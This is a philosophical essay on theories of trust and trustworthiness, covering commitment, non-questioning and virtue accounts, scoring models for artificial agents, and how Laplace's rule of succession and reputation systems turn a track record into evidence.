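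A more awkward problem is that trustees don't always know that someone trusts them. Baier allowed for this, and Nguyen describes a walker who crosses dangerous ground by stepping exactly where a stranger ahead of him steps. The stranger may not know that anyone is following. One could reply that she would take more care if she knew, but the walker may think only that she seems to know where the ground is safe, and have no opinion about whether she would take more care.

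### Commitment

Hawley proposed in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it. On this account, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where we think there is no commitment.

This last possibility is the main attraction of the theory. Kant's neighbours don't trust him to take his walk, but if one of them decides that he is getting old and buys a better clock, she doesn't distrust him either. Hawley can explain both, because Kant has made no commitment to walk. If the colleague with the large lunches had agreed to share them every day, though, Hawley thinks it would be reasonable to feel betrayed and expect an apology when there was nothing to eat. The tennis player distrusts her rival because she believes he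 is committed to following the rules but doesn't rely on him to do so.

The landlady is a harder case. Her lodger presumably has an unspoken commitment not to steal from her, and she relies on him to leave the diamonds alone. If that were enough, Hawley's theory would imply that she trusts him. She expects him to do what the commitment requires, but she isn't counting on the commitment to influence him. To avoid the implication, Hawley needs relying on someone "to meet" a commitment to include counting on the commitment to influence them. But then the trustee's motives matter after all, which Hawley had hoped to avoid.

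Simpson notes that belief in a commitment is easy to acquire and is little indication of whether the person will keep it. For example, the shopkeeper paid for a sample order that she did not expect to arrive, although the supplier had certainly committed himself to sending it. If sending the money counts as relying on him, she trusted him by Hawley's definition while expecting to lose her money. Hawley could answer that the shopkeeper was only making a bet, since she would not have cleared a shelf for the goods.

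The most common objection is that we trust people who have made no commitment. Andrew Kirton uses the case of a shipwrecked sailor. A more everyday example is a swimmer with cramp who shouts to a family on the beach. He has never met them and they have promised him nothing, but if they saw him and ignored him, he would feel more than disappointment.

Hawley allows commitments to be implicit, so she might say that anybody living among other people has an implicit commitment to help in an emergency. But if the family have that commitment even without doing anything to take it on, it is hard to distinguish from an obligation. Her theory then becomes much like the view that trust is a demand about what people ought to do. Philip Nickel openly defends such a view, holding that when we trust people we ascribe an obligation to them. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* also argues against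 Hawley's theory, but proposes to revise it.

### Trust without questions

All these theories assume that only people, or things like people, can be trusted. Nguyen rejects this assumption. Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and earthquake survivors say that the ground betrayed them. Most philosophers would say that the climbers merely rely on the rope and that the survivors are using a metaphor, but Nguyen thinks that trusting a rope really is different from merely relying on it.

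Suppose a beginner halfway up a climbing wall has read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and believes it. She is relying on the rope with her life, but she keeps wondering whether it will hold. An experienced climber on the same wall gives the rope no thought and concentrates on the climb. Nguyen thinks that only the experienced climber really trusts the rope. He describes a training method in which beginners jump off from just above their last anchor point until they are bored, then climb a little higher and repeat it. The beginners already had evidence that the rope would hold, and the jumps gradually make them confident enough to stop thinking about it.

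Nguyen proposes that to trust something to do a task is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do the task. This attitude combines a disposition to accept this immediately with a disposition to resist reopening the matter. The resistance has limits. A single uneven paving stone doesn't make us start testing the pavement, but an earthquake may. Trust in this sense comes in degrees, since dispositions can be stronger or weaker. It is also compatible with having checked beforehand, as when a climber inspects a rope carefully and then stops thinking about it.

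Nguyen draws evidence against the expectation view from his own experience. Another driver lost control on a country road and hit his car head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and he says he would have given the same assessment of the average driver's goodwill and responsiveness. But he could no longer drive without suspicion. If his estimate of other drivers was unchanged, his trust cannot have been that estimate. A sceptic might doubt his report, because someone who has just been in a crash may well feel that another is more likely than he would admit. The example of the beginner on the wall is more convincing, since she can be sure about the rope and still be unable to stop worrying.

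This is somewhat similar to the game theorists' idea that trusting people means checking on them less often. But a player in one of those games might check less often only because checking is expensive, and still worry constantly about what the other player is doing.

If we can trust a rope, can it betray us, even though it has made no promise and bears us no goodwill? Nguyen starts with memory, which can't make commitments either, though people say that theirs has betrayed them. He suggests that they feel this way because memory is normally part of how they think and act, and it has stopped working as a part should. He calls this feeling alienation, and regards it as a form of betrayal or at least a close relative.

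According to Nguyen, we extend the same attitude to tools and surroundings once we have made them part of what we do. This is why a driver reacts so sharply when the steering fails, while a shelf that collapses under some books is only very annoying. We can be betrayed by an object without being wronged by it, and Nguyen does not claim that the object deserves moral blame.

Sanford Goldberg explains our anger at a broken phone differently, as anger at the company that made it. This is plausible for a new phone. It works less well for an old rope, because the climber wants to know what has happened to the rope since she bought it, and it doesn't apply at all to the ground, which nobody designed.

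Nguyen's definition, in turn, covers too much. Suppose the landlady goes away for the weekend and never thinks about her lodger. She relies on him to leave the diamonds alone and has stopped questioning whether he will, so by Nguyen's definition she trusts him to do so. But Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as only one form of trust, so he can say that she trusts the lodger as she trusts her floorboards, not as she would trust a person.

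### Several forms of trust

Simpson concludes more generally that philosophers should stop trying to define trust. He divides existing theories into cognitive ones, on which trust should be judged mainly by whether it fits the facts about the trustee, and non-cognitive ones, on which it should be judged mainly by practical standards, as intentions are. The expectation view is cognitive, and most theories based on emotions or demands are not. He says he has found counterexamples to every definition he knows of. For instance, theories that require goodwill or optimism do not fit a group of ruthless oligarchs fixing prices, one of whom raises her prices first and trusts the others to follow because she has good reason to think they will. The cases of the two-year-old and the lapsed friendship count against theories based on demands.

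Simpson doubts that more effort will produce a definition of trust, even if philosophers haven't been trying for very long, because people use the word for different kinds of thing. A husband who resolves to trust his wife and not be jealous is talking about an emotion. "I trust you to return the car in time" expresses a demand, while "I know you are honourable; I trust you" expresses a belief. When a patrol follows its scout, trusting him to spot an ambush, its trust may simply be the act of following him. Simpson suggests that all these uses developed from one root idea, reliance on the free cooperation of others, unlike the two meanings of "bank", which share a word by accident.

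Although people use the word "trust" in many ways, a philosopher could still pick out one central kind of trust and set the rest aside, just as zoologists study fish even though people also call starfish and jellyfish "fish". But she would need a reason for choosing that kind, and many disputes in this area seem to consist of people insisting that their own favourite examples are the real cases of trust.

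Simpson therefore starts from what makes trust valuable. Trust lets people achieve far more than they could alone, provided they trust the trustworthy and avoid the untrustworthy, so trust of this kind should follow the evidence. Trust also expresses respect and forms part of friendships, and for these reasons people sometimes trust beyond the evidence. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Bishop Myriel takes in Jean Valjean, a former convict, who steals his silver. When the police bring Valjean back, Myriel lets him keep the silver, adds the candlesticks and tells him to use it all to become an honest man. Myriel has no good evidence that Valjean will do so, but Simpson regards his act as trust, and as admirable.

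If Simpson is right, the expectation view is wrong as a general definition but roughly right about trust that follows the evidence. It fits the shopkeeper deciding whether to pay a supplier in advance. It fits Myriel only if he secretly thought Valjean would probably prove trustworthy, and the story makes sense without that assumption.

Even for the shopkeeper, the view needs a qualification, because Simpson's root idea is reliance on *free* cooperation. He argues that people do not cooperate freely when they act because of threats, deception or manipulation. Kant doesn't cooperate with his neighbours at all, and the lodger leaves the diamonds alone only because he is mistaken about what they are. So even an accurate prediction of someone's behaviour is not enough for trust. The truster has to expect the other person to do their part freely, and an unbroken record of good behaviour may not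 show whether they have been doing so.

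## Whether trustworthiness is a property or a reason to trust

Suppose a locksmith has let herself into four hundred houses in ten years and has never stolen anything. On the track-record view, she is trustworthy because this record gives her customers good reason to trust her. That "because" has two readings. On the constitutive reading, being trustworthy consists in having a record of this kind, as being a war veteran consists in having served in a war. On the evidential reading, the record is evidence of something else about her, such as honesty, which she would have even if nobody had ever hired her.

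A customer who knows a worker's good record will hire her whether trustworthiness is a property or a reason to trust. The difference matters for people who have no record, or whose record leaves out something important.

Most philosophers treat trustworthiness as a property of the trustee, which seems to favour the evidential reading. But some researchers who model systems of interacting programs have good reasons for adopting something very like the constitutive reading.

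### Trustworthiness as a score

Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) analyses "e-trust", her term for trust in digital settings, between artificial agents, here programs that share out tasks among themselves in a distributed system. These agents have no feelings or hunches, so a designer can specify exactly how they choose a trustee. In Taddeo's model, an agent scores a potential trustee by dividing its past successes at similar goals by its attempts, and counts it as trustworthy only if the score is above a threshold.

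Suppose a program that buys office supplies needs another program to collect prices. One candidate has succeeded in 470 of 500 attempts, a score of 0.94, and another in 400 of 500, a score of 0.80. If the threshold for trustworthiness is 0.90, only the first is trustworthy. The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can set it themselves at a level above their average performance. The threshold also has a minimum, because a rational agent would not delegate a task if delegating were riskier than doing the task itself and brought no more benefit. Each score applies to one kind of goal, since a program that is excellent at collecting data about a user's purchases may be terrible at keeping the data private.

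Taddeo compares trustworthiness to a chronicle of an agent's actions, and to a shop sign reading "Smith & Son 1878", where the firm's long history serves as a guarantee of its future work. Every agent in the system can consult the chronicle, so one agent can trust another it has never dealt with. But no agent trusts another that has no chronicle. Two agents without chronicles can still work together, as Robinson Crusoe and Friday did at first, but trust develops only if the results are good.

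The model also includes a formula, though it measures trust and not trustworthiness:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the level of resources, from 0 to 1, that the truster spends on supervising or replacing the trustee, and y is the level of e-trust. At x = 0, y is 1, which is complete trust. At x = 0.5 it is 0, and at x = 1 it is −1, which is complete distrust. At x = 0.25, y is 0.125. Designers can replace the cube with another odd power to suit the circumstances, and a fifth power lowers that value to about 0.03. The success ratio, which is not in the formula, determines which agents are worth trusting. The formula then measures trust by how little the truster spends on supervising or replacing them.

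Burgess (2026) reaches a similar idea through promise theory in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*. The framework dates from 2004 and treats people, machines and cells as agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. Burgess describes trustworthiness as the "sum history of prior interactions" with an agent, reduced to a single value, V. Whoever relies on the promise works out V, and may include hearsay. A simple machine with no history may have to start from a 50-50 guess and revise it later.

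The agent relying on the promise, which Burgess calls the receiver, can use V to decide how often to check on the sender who made it. He borrows the form of his equation from kinetic energy:

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ)

In this equation, v is the rate of checking, V_S is the value the receiver assigns to the sender, and V_R is the value it assigns to its own efforts in accepting the promise. "Risk" is the shortfall the receiver will tolerate, and ρ is a scaling factor. For example, if ρ is 2 and V_R is 1, a receiver that tolerates no risk and values the sender at 0.75 checks at a rate of 0.5. If it values the sender at 0.5 instead, the rate rises to about 0.71. If it values the sender at 0.75 but tolerates a risk of 0.09, the rate is 0.4. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between these rates are meaningful.

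The main practical advantage of both accounts is that a program can compute a score but cannot inspect another agent's character. But neither author keeps strictly to the constitutive reading. Taddeo also describes trustworthiness as an agent's ability to achieve a goal, and Burgess also describes it as the likelihood that an agent will keep its promise. Neither an ability nor a likelihood is the same thing as a history. If a shop redesigns its website overnight, a program that reads prices from the site may no longer be able to do so, even though its record of 470 successes is unchanged.

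### Where the score goes wrong

On her first morning, the locksmith had no record. By Taddeo's ratio she had succeeded 0 times out of 0, which gives no score, and on Burgess's account a customer might have started her at 50-50. Neither result describes how trustworthy she was. Ten years later, her customers would say that she had been trustworthy from the start, not that she became trustworthy around the thirtieth house.

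Presumably she never stole anything because she was trustworthy. The constitutive reading also rules out this explanation, because if her trustworthiness were just the fact that she had never stolen anything, it could not explain that fact.

It seems better to say that people earn trust, or a reputation, than that they earn trustworthiness. The locksmith had demonstrated nothing on her first morning, but she was already honest, as her later work showed. One could object that people do have to earn trustworthiness. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call it a property intrinsic to the trustee, but they also say that we call physicians trustworthy because they have demonstrated that they deserve our trust.

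Taddeo's rule may still be good policy. A householder who gives his keys only to locksmiths with a proven record treats an honest beginner the same as a dishonest one. That may be sensible, since he cannot tell them apart, but it doesn't follow that they are equally trustworthy.

Records can also be misleading. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without a medical qualification before a court found her guilty of fraud. Durán and Pozzi point out that her patients very likely trusted her to be competent, because they did not know that she had never been to medical school.

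The discovery of Alemi's fraud showed that she had never been trustworthy. But if trustworthiness were a value that each person works out from what they know, she would have been trustworthy for her patients until the fraud came to light.

A defender can count the false degree even though nobody knew about it, as with the babysitter who slept with her headphones on. But it is hard to see why one entry should count for so much. If an impostor sees 20,000 patients and 19,000 get better, as many would have without treatment, the impostor scores 0.95 by Taddeo's ratio. The false degree outweighs all those recoveries because it shows that the impostor lacks training and is willing to deceive patients about it. Anyone who gives it that weight is already using the record as evidence of something beyond the record itself.

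Suppose Omar, who owns a garage, has repaired Priya's car well a dozen times, but Tom knows that Omar once charged an elderly customer for a part he never fitted. Priya says that Omar is trustworthy, and Tom says that he isn't. On Burgess's account, each may be reporting a value of their own, in which case they don't disagree, just as two people don't disagree when one is hungry and the other isn't. But if Tom told Priya about the missing part, she would wonder whether she had been wrong about Omar, rather than conclude that he was trustworthy for her and untrustworthy for Tom.

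People can be trustworthy towards some and not others. Omar might be honest with regular customers and cheat everyone else. Priya could then trust him with her car and the elderly customer couldn't, but this difference would depend on how Omar treats them, not on what they know.

Counting hearsay makes the difficulty worse. If a competitor spreads a false rumour about the garage, Omar's value falls for everyone who believes it, so on the constitutive reading the rumour has made him less trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi cite Miranda Fricker's work on people who fail to trust someone trustworthy because of prejudice about, for example, gender or race. That description makes sense only if the victims were trustworthy even though they weren't trusted.

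The constitutive reading is more plausible as an account of reliability than of trustworthiness. We call a bus service reliable when it has run consistently, even if it is always ten minutes late, and we might hesitate to call a new service reliable before it has run. Trustworthiness seems to imply doing something well, and a client may judge a financial adviser trustworthy from her qualifications without knowing how any of her investments turned out.

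A qualification matters to the client because it indicates competence. Obtaining it is also a past event, but not a past success at managing a client's money. Even reliability may not need a history, since a well-designed new pump may be reliable before anyone switches it on.

### Interests and virtues

If trustworthiness is a property, we still need to know which one. According to *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, philosophers have said little about this directly, but their theories of trust imply answers. For example, Baier's theory that trusting people means depending on their goodwill suggests that trustworthy people are those who act out of goodwill.

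Russell Hardin explains trustworthiness by self-interest. On his "encapsulated interest" account, trustworthy people make the truster's interests part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. A plumber may do careful work for a letting agent because she gives him forty jobs a year and he wants to keep getting them. He has this motive as soon as she offers him the arrangement, before he has done any work for her, so the account does not require a record of past behaviour. It also suits dealings between people who know little about each other except what their interests are.

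In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McLeod objects to Hardin's account with the case of a sexist employer. He treats the women who work for him reasonably well so that they will stay and he can daydream about having sex with them. They have an interest in not being objectified, but as long as they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest without endangering the relationship. He has adopted enough of their other interests to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account. McLeod thinks the women would deny he was trustworthy if they knew why he employed them. She concludes that Hardin has described only reliability.

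Hardin could answer that trust is a three-part relation. The women can trust their employer to pay them on time, though they can't trust him to respect them. This is a fair reply about wages, but his decent treatment of each woman depends on his daydreams, and he may lose interest in keeping her if she stops featuring in them. Ten years of good treatment from him might look exactly like ten years from a decent employer. The two men differ in what they would do if circumstances changed, which the women may never have had a chance to see.

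Nancy Nyquist Potter looks for trustworthiness in a person's character instead. She distinguishes specific trustworthiness, which belongs to a particular relationship, from full trustworthiness, which is a virtue and extends to everyone. A fully trustworthy person, on her account, responds to trust in ways that are appropriate given the relationship and other virtues such as justice and compassion. This doesn't require doing whatever people trust us to do. A man whose friend trusts him to hide a murder can refuse without showing any defect of character. Following Aristotle, Potter adds that a fully trustworthy person takes neither too much nor too little care of what others entrust to them. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple while the parents are out, for example, may be taking too much care.

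Karen Jones replies that if trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice. Nobody has a duty to display a vice, but she thinks we can have a duty to be untrustworthy, because two people may count on us to do incompatible things. Suppose a surgeon has told her daughter she will come to her concert, and has told a colleague she will take over his operation if his wife goes into labour. If the baby arrives on the night of the concert, the surgeon has to let one of them down.

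McLeod suggests two replies for Potter. The surgeon may disappoint her daughter's trust without being untrustworthy, or she may be untrustworthy in the specific sense but not the full one. The first reply seems right for a single unlucky evening. If she rings at once, explains and makes up for it later, few people will think worse of her character. But a surgeon who promises the same evening to two people every week is making promises she has no good reason to think she can keep, which is more than bad luck.

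### Commitments and obligations

In *How to be trustworthy* (2019), Hawley defends a core notion of trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments. In the chapter *Trustworthiness*, she explains that this takes caution in making new commitments and diligence in keeping existing ones, but does not depend on the person's motives for keeping them. In a 2015 blog post, *Featured Philosop-her*, she suggests that many of us are untrustworthy through overcommitment much more often than through deliberate dishonesty. Her own examples include unanswered emails, outings she had promised her children, and the book she was supposed to be writing about trustworthiness.

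Alemi's case fits this account easily. Anyone who practises as a psychiatrist takes on commitments to patients, and Alemi lacked the medical training to fulfil hers. Hawley also holds that to assert something is to promise to speak truthfully, so people who falsely claim to have a medical degree break that promise as they make it.

The account is also negative, in that people can be trustworthy while making hardly any commitments. On her first morning, the locksmith had no successes and therefore no score on Taddeo's model, but she had also broken no commitments, so Hawley's account gives no reason to call her untrustworthy. The same is true of a thief on his first morning as a locksmith. If "avoiding" meant only having left no commitments unfulfilled so far, trustworthiness would be another kind of record, in which everyone started with a perfect score. Hawley's account is more plausible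 if we take caution and diligence to be lasting traits, which the thief may lack from the start.

A man who answers every request with "I'll see what I can do" will break few commitments, but it seems odd to call him a model of trustworthiness. In her blog post, Hawley describes a vice of over-caution, in which a person stays blameless by avoiding responsibilities. She also argues that friendship and work involve "meta-commitments", which are commitments to take on further commitments. If the man is somebody's friend, he has already committed himself to saying yes sometimes. According to the University of St Andrews' 2019 notice of *How to be Trustworthy*, Hawley adds that people in difficult personal circumstances face greater obstacles to being trustworthy. This is plausible, since a person with an unreliable car and two jobs will find it harder to keep even modest promises.

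Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that avoiding commitments does not make something trustworthy. They imagine a self-driving car that never commits to driving anyone anywhere. It has no unfulfilled commitments, but they think it is less trustworthy, if it is trustworthy at all, than a car that takes on such commitments and sometimes fails to meet them.

On Kelp and Simion's own account, in *What is trustworthiness?* (2023), trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations rather than one's commitments. A disposition is a tendency that something can have without ever showing it, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. So the locksmith could have been trustworthy before she had entered any house.

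The account also allows for degrees of trustworthiness. Simion and Kelp define a person as maximally trustworthy to do something if she has a maximally strong disposition to fulfil her obligations to do it. The closer she comes to this, the more trustworthy she is. When we call someone trustworthy without qualification, we mean that she comes close enough by the standards of the conversation. These standards set which obligations matter, which Simion and Kelp call breadth, and how strong the disposition to fulfil them must be, which they call depth.

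For instance, suppose a pharmacist hardly ever gets a dose wrong and never gossips about her customers, but steals from the stock. Her patients care about doses and discretion, so they may be right to call her a trustworthy pharmacist. Her employer also cares about the stock, so its auditor may be right to call her untrustworthy. As with Priya and Tom on Burgess's account, the patients and the auditor can differ without either being mistaken, but here the difference comes from what they need from her, not from what they know about her. If the patients learned about the theft, her disposition wouldn't change, though they might start to care about more than doses and discretion.

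Like Hawley's, this account does not require a special motive, but it can still exclude the landlady's lodger. He had no strong disposition to fulfil his obligation not to steal, because he would have taken her diamonds as soon as he discovered they weren't glass.

A bank clerk who longs to steal but is terrified of prison is a harder case. If his terror very strongly disposes him to leave the money alone, he counts as trustworthy with it on this account. Philosophers who think trustworthiness requires goodwill will say that the account describes mere reliability. Kelsall, in *'Trusting-to' and 'trusting-as'*, defends theories that require no particular motive and argues that the theories requiring one are inadequate. On either view, the bank needs to know whether the clerk would still leave the money alone if he thought he couldn't be caught.

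### What a record is still for

The evidential reading keeps much of what made the track-record view attractive. The locksmith's four hundred honest visits still give her customers good reason to trust her. The scores are still useful too. Taddeo's ratio can serve as an estimate of how well a program will do, and Burgess's 50-50 guess reasonably represents a customer's ignorance about a beginner, even though it describes the beginner poorly. Similarly, doctors need a thermometer reading to treat a fever, even though the patient would have the fever without it.

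The evidential reading gives up the definition, since it takes a good record to bear only on whether trust is justified. The case of Priya and Tom is then no difficulty, because they have different evidence about Omar, and so Priya may be justified in trusting him and Tom in refusing to.

The evidential reading also requires us to ask why the locksmith never stole anything. We would not need to ask this if trustworthiness consisted in having entered four hundred houses without stealing. If her employer had sent a supervisor with her every time, she would have the same record, but it would be much weaker evidence of honesty.

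But the past can do more than provide evidence. The promises people made last month help determine what they owe this month, and their training helps determine what they can do. Perhaps the locksmith was only moderately honest at first, and grew more scrupulous because so many strangers handed her their keys. Her history would then partly explain why she is trustworthy, but her trustworthiness would not consist in that history. If her files burned and all her old customers forgot her, she would be just as trustworthy, but her next customer would need another reason to trust her.

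## How much a track record supports

If a good record is only evidence of trustworthiness, anyone relying on it needs to know how strong that evidence is. Suppose a pianist is thinking of letting Victor, a removal man, carry her grand piano down two flights of stairs. He has done a hundred jobs and never broken anything. To decide from this record, she has to choose which jobs to include, count the successes and failures among them, combine the count with what she already believed about removal men, and compare the result with what she could lose.

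It is hard to decide which of Victor's hundred jobs to count. Only three involved a piano. All hundred are relevant if pianos break for the same reasons as wardrobes, such as somebody slipping on the stairs, but she should give the three more weight if moving a piano takes special knowledge. She could also narrow the category to grand pianos on steep staircases, which would include none of Victor's jobs. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a category the reference class problem, and no formula solves it.

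She also has to decide what counts as a failure. Victor may never have broken anything but still arrived two hours late for half his jobs, which matters if her lease ends at noon.

### From a count to a probability

Using the proportion of jobs that went well, 100 out of 100, as the estimate would make the pianist overconfident. She would be certain that Victor won't drop her piano, and she would have been just as certain after his first job.

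In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrates a better method with an urn holding two balls, each either white or black. Somebody draws a white ball, puts it back, and draws a white ball again. Either both balls are white, in which case this result was certain, or only one is, in which case its probability was 1/4. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now four to one that both balls are white. The probability that the next draw is white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

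Victor is like an urn with very many possible mixtures, because his chance of completing a job safely could be anything from 0 to 1. Laplace's method treats every value as equally likely at first, weights each by how probable it makes the observed record, and takes the average. For s successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Mathematicians call this the rule of succession. It is the proportion of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For a beginner it gives 1/2. For Victor it gives 101/102, or about 99 per cent, if the pianist counts all his jobs, and 4/5 if she counts only the three with pianos.

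The rule assumes that Victor's chance of success is the same on every job, and that one job doesn't affect another. Laplace gives the example of changing the coin before each throw. Nothing stays the same from one throw to the next, so it would be absurd to take earlier throws into account.

The rule also assumes that we know nothing relevant except the count. Laplace applied it to the sun, assuming it had risen every day for five thousand years, and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that it would rise the next day. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands why it rises. The pianist knows something about removal men too. If she thinks they typically break something on one job in fifty, she could start with 49 imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. Her estimate would then be 98 per cent for a beginner and 149/150, or 99.3 per cent, for Victor.

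### Updating

Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, objects to theories that base trust on objective assessments of risk. He argues that rational people have to choose based on what they know, so how much they can trust depends on an estimate that they update as they learn more. Hardin regards a long relationship as only one source of this knowledge, so the pianist can also draw on what she knows about other removal men.

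Hardin also argues that bad early experiences may leave people less trusting later, so that they miss chances of mutual gain. The rule of succession shows how this could happen to someone perfectly rational. Suppose two women move to a city where nine strangers in ten are honest, though neither knows this. Each starts with an estimate of 1/2 and will do business with strangers as long as her estimate is above 0.4. One has a good first experience, which raises her estimate to 2/3. She carries on, and in time her estimate will probably approach 0.9. The other meets a cheat first, and her estimate falls to 1/3. She stops dealing with strangers, so she gets no more evidence from them and her estimate stays at 1/3. She may never find out that she trusts too little, whereas people who trust too much tend to discover their mistake because they keep dealing with strangers.

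Websites face the same problem of turning experience into an estimate. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, propose a way for online markets to combine customers' feedback. If a seller has g units of good feedback and b units of bad, the expected chance that the next transaction goes well is

(g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

Since g + b is the total amount of feedback, this is the rule of succession again. In the paper's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8. The paper's version also allows fractions, so a customer who is half satisfied can add 0.5 to both g and b.

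The beta reputation system is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. A seller with seven good reports and one bad one gets an estimate of 0.8. A seller with 79 good reports and 19 bad ones gets the same estimate, but the curve is only about a third as wide. One more bad report would lower the first seller's estimate to 0.73 and the second's only to 0.79.

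### A hundred successes and no failures

Suppose the pianist was right to count all of Victor's jobs and start from Laplace's assumptions. The probability that his next job goes well is 101/102. The probability that his next hundred jobs all go well is

101/102 × 102/103 × … × 200/201 = 101/201

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. This is only about 50 per cent. A company that hires Victor for another hundred jobs should therefore think it about as likely as not that he will break something.

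Multiplying 101/102 by itself a hundred times gives about 37 per cent, which is too low because each further success would be more evidence that Victor is careful, and so would raise the fraction for the next one.

Surgeons often have records like Victor's. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) noted that surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They recommended a rule from the statistician Hanley. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For a surgeon with no deaths in a hundred operations, the upper limit for the probability of a death is about 3 per cent.

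The 3 comes from calculating how high the failure rate p could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning less than 5 per cent likely. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n. A surgeon with a true failure rate of 3 per cent would get through a hundred operations without a failure only about one time in twenty.

| True failure rate | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
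|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | less than 0.01% |
| 3 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

A hundred successes are therefore excellent evidence that a surgeon is not terrible. But they hardly help to distinguish a surgeon who fails once in a thousand operations from one who fails once in ten thousand, because both would probably have a clean record after a hundred operations. The difference matters a great deal if failure means a patient's death. To bring the upper limit on the death rate down to 1 in 10,000, a surgeon would need 30,000 operations without a death, which would take a century at 300 a year.

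The higher the stakes, the longer a record needs to be. After n successes and no failures, the rule of succession gives odds of n + 1 to one that the next attempt will succeed. Trusting someone is worthwhile when the odds of good behaviour exceed the ratio of possible loss to possible gain. Victor's 100 successful jobs therefore justify risking a loss of up to 101 times the gain. If he charges £200 less than a specialist firm that never breaks anything, the pianist should hire him if a broken piano would leave her less than £20,200 worse off. If she counts only his three piano jobs, the odds are four to one and the limit is £800.

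When there have been no failures, the estimate also depends heavily on the starting belief. Statisticians have proposed several "noninformative" starting points for people who know nothing, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that they can give conflicting results. A common alternative to Laplace's rule starts with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. This puts Victor's chance of breaking something on the next job at about 0.5 per cent, half of Laplace's figure.

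The paper argues that using the upper limit of 3 per cent as a precaution can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a hospital has an old technique that it knows injures 2 per cent of patients, and a new one that has been used a hundred times without injury. Laplace's rule puts the new technique's risk at about 1 per cent. A hospital that used the upper limit would keep the old technique and probably injure more people. The paper recommends using all the available information to form the starting belief, and then taking account of the whole range of uncertainty. This seems right, though a surgeon's honest opinion of his own technique may not be the best source of that information.

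### What weakens a record

The arithmetic so far treats all successes as equally good evidence, but a success is good evidence of care only if a careless person would probably have failed. Suppose a careless removal man breaks something on one job in a thousand when moving boxes of paperbacks, and on one job in four when moving a piano. He would have about a 90 per cent chance of completing a hundred paperback jobs without damage, but only about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten piano jobs without damage. If Victor's hundred jobs were mostly paperbacks, they are much weaker evidence of care than ten successful piano jobs would be.

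A record of honesty when there was little to gain from cheating is weak evidence that someone will be honest when there is a lot to gain. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. The buyer became suspicious, and the sale fell through just before the purchase. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had built up by making honest sales and by rating each other favourably. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a seller can "cash in" a reputation through a single profitable fraud.

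Their system can reduce this problem by giving more weight to feedback from expensive transactions. If each postcard sale has a weight of 0.01, a hundred good sales count as one success, and the estimate for the seller is about 67 per cent instead of 99. But a patient fraudster could still make a few expensive honest sales before cheating.

Records can also omit failures. Suppose Victor has done 125 jobs and broken something on 25 of them, but only his 100 satisfied customers wrote reviews. The pianist would estimate his chance of success at 99 per cent, but the full record supports about 80 per cent. Something like this may happen on eBay. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research by Resnick and colleagues, who found that ratings there were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated. This suggests that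 users return favours and retaliate, so an unhappy buyer may not leave a negative rating for fear of getting one in return.

A seller with a bad record may be able to escape it by changing names. A seller with three good reports and seven bad ones has an estimate of 4/12, or about 33 per cent, which would rise to 50 per cent if they started again as a stranger. Jøsang and Ismail do not solve this problem, because they assume that nobody can change identity.

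Even a complete record becomes less useful as people pass it on. Laplace imagines twenty witnesses, each of whom hears about an incident from the one before. If each testimony has a 9/10 probability of being true, the probability of the incident is less than 1/8 by the end of the chain. He complains that historians have not paid enough attention to this loss, which he compares to the way an object looks less clear through several panes of glass.

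Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of a report according to the reputation of the person who makes it. Suppose a reviewer says that Victor has done a hundred jobs without a breakage, and the reviewer's own record is eight good reports and no bad ones. Their formula then counts the hundred successes as about seven, and the estimate for Victor falls from 99 to 89 per cent. If the reviewer has three good reports and three bad ones, the hundred successes count as little more than one, and the estimate is 68 per cent.

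Reports must also be independent to be added together. If four neighbours praise Victor to a pianist, but all heard about him from the same cousin, the pianist effectively has only one report.

Finally, Victor or his circumstances may have changed. Suppose he completes 25 jobs safely, then hires a clumsy assistant and breaks something on each of the next five. The rule of succession still gives 26/32, or 81 per cent, for the next job, which is far too high. Jøsang and Ismail therefore include a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of old feedback each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the estimate after the five breakages is about 56 per cent. The disadvantage is that old successes lose weight too. However many jobs Victor completes safely, they never count as more than ten, so the estimate cannot rise above 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

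### One proven deception

Suppose that on Victor's next job he drops a vase and tells the customer it was already cracked, but her security camera recorded him dropping it. If we count this as one failure after a hundred successes, the rule of succession gives 101/103, or about 98 per cent. That might be reasonable if he had dropped the vase and admitted it, since careful people have accidents. But most people would rightly think much worse of him for lying.

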